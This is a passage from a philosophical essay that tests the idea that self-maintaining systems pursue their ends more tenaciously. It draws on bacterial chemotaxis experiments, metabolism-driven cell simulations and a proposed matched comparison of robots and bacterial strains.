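Adler concluded that extensive use of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bacterium to be attracted to it. The bacterium responds to what its receptors detect, which explains the fourth finding, because similar molecules would compete for the same receptor. Much of a bacterium's pursuit therefore works like a torpedo's, although only the bacterium is self-maintaining. The third finding also counts against the idea that pursuit stops when the need is met.

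Later experiments complicate this. Adler had found that glycerol did not attract *E. coli*, even though the bacterium uses it extensively. But Egbert and colleagues report that another group observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* also moves toward oxygen only if it can use the oxygen.

Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, does almost the reverse of what Adler found. Unusable copies of its foods do not attract it. If an experimenter blocks its use of one food, it stops swimming toward that food but still swims toward others. If it already has a chemical it can use, it stops swimming toward all the other attractants researchers have tested. This is good evidence that some living things stop pursuing an end once they have met their need.

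Both species have to maintain themselves, so self-maintenance alone can't explain why they pursue their ends differently. The explanation must include how each cell's metabolism connects to its swimming. This supports the equal-equipment prediction only indirectly, because nobody has matched the two species in other respects.

A defender of the need-based view can answer that a good regulator shouldn't follow metabolism too closely. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue in *Adaptivity* that an adaptive organism needs a regulatory subsystem partly separate from the rest of its metabolism. A receptor that detects food in advance is useful for the same reason as the cold-sensing nerves in a cow's skin. On this view, it isn't surprising that receptors sometimes respond to chemicals the cell can't use.

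This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the upkeep prediction. If the receptors work the same way regardless of the cell's present state, having something to lose makes no difference to how the cell swims from one second to the next. Natural selection might still favour receptors for useful chemicals, but it could do so whether or not anything mattered to the individual cell.

### Simulated cells that respond to their own metabolism

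Egbert and colleagues built a model to find out how much a cell could do if its metabolism controlled its swimming directly. Each simulated bacterium takes in a source of energy and a raw material and turns them into a product that speeds up the reaction that makes it. The product breaks down over time, so the cell has to keep making more.

The more product a cell contains, the more often it tumbles. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly where it is, while a hungry one swims further between tumbles and wanders until it reaches a place where it can make enough product. The cell has no receptors and doesn't compare the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago.

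In each trial, 100 of these bacteria started evenly spaced in a square with sides of 200 units. They gathered around a source of food, as one would hope. The other experiments changed what the cells could use:

- **Other food everywhere.** When a second kind of food was available throughout the square, the bacteria no longer gathered at the original source.
- **A blocked food.** The bacteria gathered in two corners with different foods. Halfway through, Egbert and colleagues added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of the foods. The cells left that corner but still gathered in the other.
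- **A poison.** When a chemical that interfered with metabolism appeared in one area, the bacteria moved away, although they had no means of detecting the chemical itself.
- **A missing ingredient.** One food was useless until a cell had picked up another chemical from a strip on the far side of the square. Only cells that had been there gathered at the food.

The first result is about stopping when the need is met, while the others are about coping with a wider variety of conditions. Egbert and colleagues give the example of two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell that responds to its metabolism would avoid each one alone and stay where it found both, whereas a cell with receptors would need special machinery to do the same. In *Behavioral metabolution*, they argue that a cell that responds to its metabolism can evaluate a new chemical on first contact.

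None of this shows greater resistance to familiar disturbances. The simulated bacteria swim in still water, so the model doesn't test whether they would hold their position in a current. The 2010 study also didn't simulate bacteria with receptors, so its comparison with them is an argument rather than an experimental result.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple simulated cells that respond only to their metabolism with ones that respond only to their surroundings. Each kind failed to stay alive in some situations, and a simple switch between the two strategies could combine their advantages. This may be because the first kind sometimes reacts too late, while the second can pursue something it can't use. If so, responding to one's own needs is a useful addition to other senses but doesn't always make a pursuit more successful.

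The 2010 model also provides less support for the upkeep prediction than its name suggests. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the cells can gather at food even if the product doesn't speed up its own production. A simpler reaction, in which food turns into a product that causes tumbling, would give much of the same behaviour. The cells need a chemical whose level rises and falls with what they can use, whether or not that chemical helps to sustain them.

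The model is limited in two other ways. Egbert and colleagues chose its reaction settings partly to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and they say other settings still need testing. The simulated cells also use no energy to swim, so a starving cell, unlike a starving animal, can search as vigorously as a well-fed one.

A simulation can show that an arrangement is enough to produce some behaviour, but not that real bacteria use that arrangement or that survival matters to them in Jonas's sense. A defender of the need-based view could add that a simulated cell doesn't maintain itself, because the computer keeps it going. But then its behaviour can't be evidence for the effects of real self-maintenance.

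### A matched comparison

A better test would compare two systems that differ only in whether reaching the end sustains them. For example, two robots could have the same light sensors, steering, motors and list of alternative ways to steer. Both would have a gauge that starts at 10, falls by 1 each minute the robot is away from the lamp and rises by 2 each minute it is beside the lamp. When the gauge drops below 4, the robot starts trying other ways to steer. When the gauge is at 10, the robot stops seeking light until the reading drops to 7.

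In the *lamp-powered robot*, the gauge shows the charge in the battery that powers the whole robot. The *independently powered robot* has a separate power supply that never runs out, and its gauge is only a number that goes up in bright light. An engineer gave both robots the same end, so the origin of the end doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the experimenter switches off the lamp for 12 minutes when both gauges read 10. The lamp-powered robot runs out of charge after 10 minutes and never moves again, while the other can return to the lamp when it comes back on. Here dependence on the end makes a robot *less* tenacious, because a long disturbance destroys its ability to respond.

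Suppose the experimenter replaces the lamp with one that is just as bright but can't charge a battery. After a little more than six minutes, the lamp-powered robot's gauge drops below 4 and the robot starts trying other ways to steer, which might take it to a working lamp. The other robot's gauge still reads 10, so it stays by the new lamp. This seems to support the upkeep prediction.

But the robots no longer have equally good sensors, because only one can detect whether a lamp can charge a battery. To correct this, the experimenter could give the independently powered robot a spare battery that charges from the lamp, drains at the same rate as the other robot's, and runs only the gauge. The readings on both gauges would then drop beside the useless lamp, and both robots would start trying something else.

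Once the gauges match, it is hard to see what could give the lamp-powered robot an advantage. The spare battery does seem to copy what makes self-maintenance useful, as a defender might object, but granting this changes the claim. Self-maintaining systems may often be more adaptable because their own condition is a good gauge of many different threats. The risk to their own survival would add nothing beyond that gauge.

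On the stricter versions of the need-based view, robots are also the wrong systems to test, because they don't make their own parts as bacteria do. An experimenter could instead compare two strains of *E. coli* that have the same receptor for a sugar, after removing from one an enzyme it needs to use the sugar. Both strains would detect the sugar equally well, but only one could live on it.

The two strains should first grow on another food, so that they start in the same condition. During the test, both would need enough of that food to keep the strain that lacks the enzyme from weakening, but not so much that neither strain needed the sugar. The experimenter should also measure swimming speed, because a weak cell may pursue the sugar less effectively even if it is just as strongly directed at it.

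The systems being compared must also be equally able to anticipate changes. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) predicts that a system that anticipates changes and adjusts its internal settings should stay more stable than one with rigid settings. If only one of the two systems could do this, its success might have nothing to do with having to maintain itself.

| Measurement | Equal-equipment prediction | Upkeep prediction |
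|---|---|---|
| The strongest and longest disturbance after which at least half the systems return to their course | The same, unless a lack of energy weakens one group | Greater when the end sustains the system |
| How many kinds of disturbance the systems recover from, including new ones, and how quickly | The same | More kinds or faster recovery when the end sustains the system, especially if the disturbance threatens its survival |
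| How much pursuit decreases when a system has met its need, and increases when the need returns | The same if both systems have the same gauge | A closer match between effort and need when the end sustains the system |

Lee and McShea's persistence formula could help with the first measurement, but the experimenter would have to calculate it separately for each strength and duration of disturbance, because a single average would hide the difference between two strains that did equally well in still water but differently in a strong current. For the third measurement, a lower persistence score after feeding would support the upkeep prediction.

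The results also have to include the systems that die. Suppose that 100 cells of one strain face a disturbance, 40 die and 54 of the survivors return to their course. The success rate is 90 per cent among the survivors but 54 per cent among all the cells. If 70 of 100 cells in another strain return, that strain is more tenacious. Counting only survivors would make the first strain seem more persistent because it leaves out the 40 cells that died.

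Similar behavior on all three measurements would be strong evidence against the upkeep prediction for this kind of pursuit. Adler's findings suggest that the strains might behave alike, at least for a sugar that *E. coli* detects through a dedicated receptor. If the strain that could use the sugar did better, the experimenter would still have to check whether using it had changed the cell's sensors or its swimming. Removing the enzyme might also have had unintended effects. Putting the missing gene back should restore the strain's ability to use the sugar. If it did but the difference in persistence remained, something else must have caused that difference.
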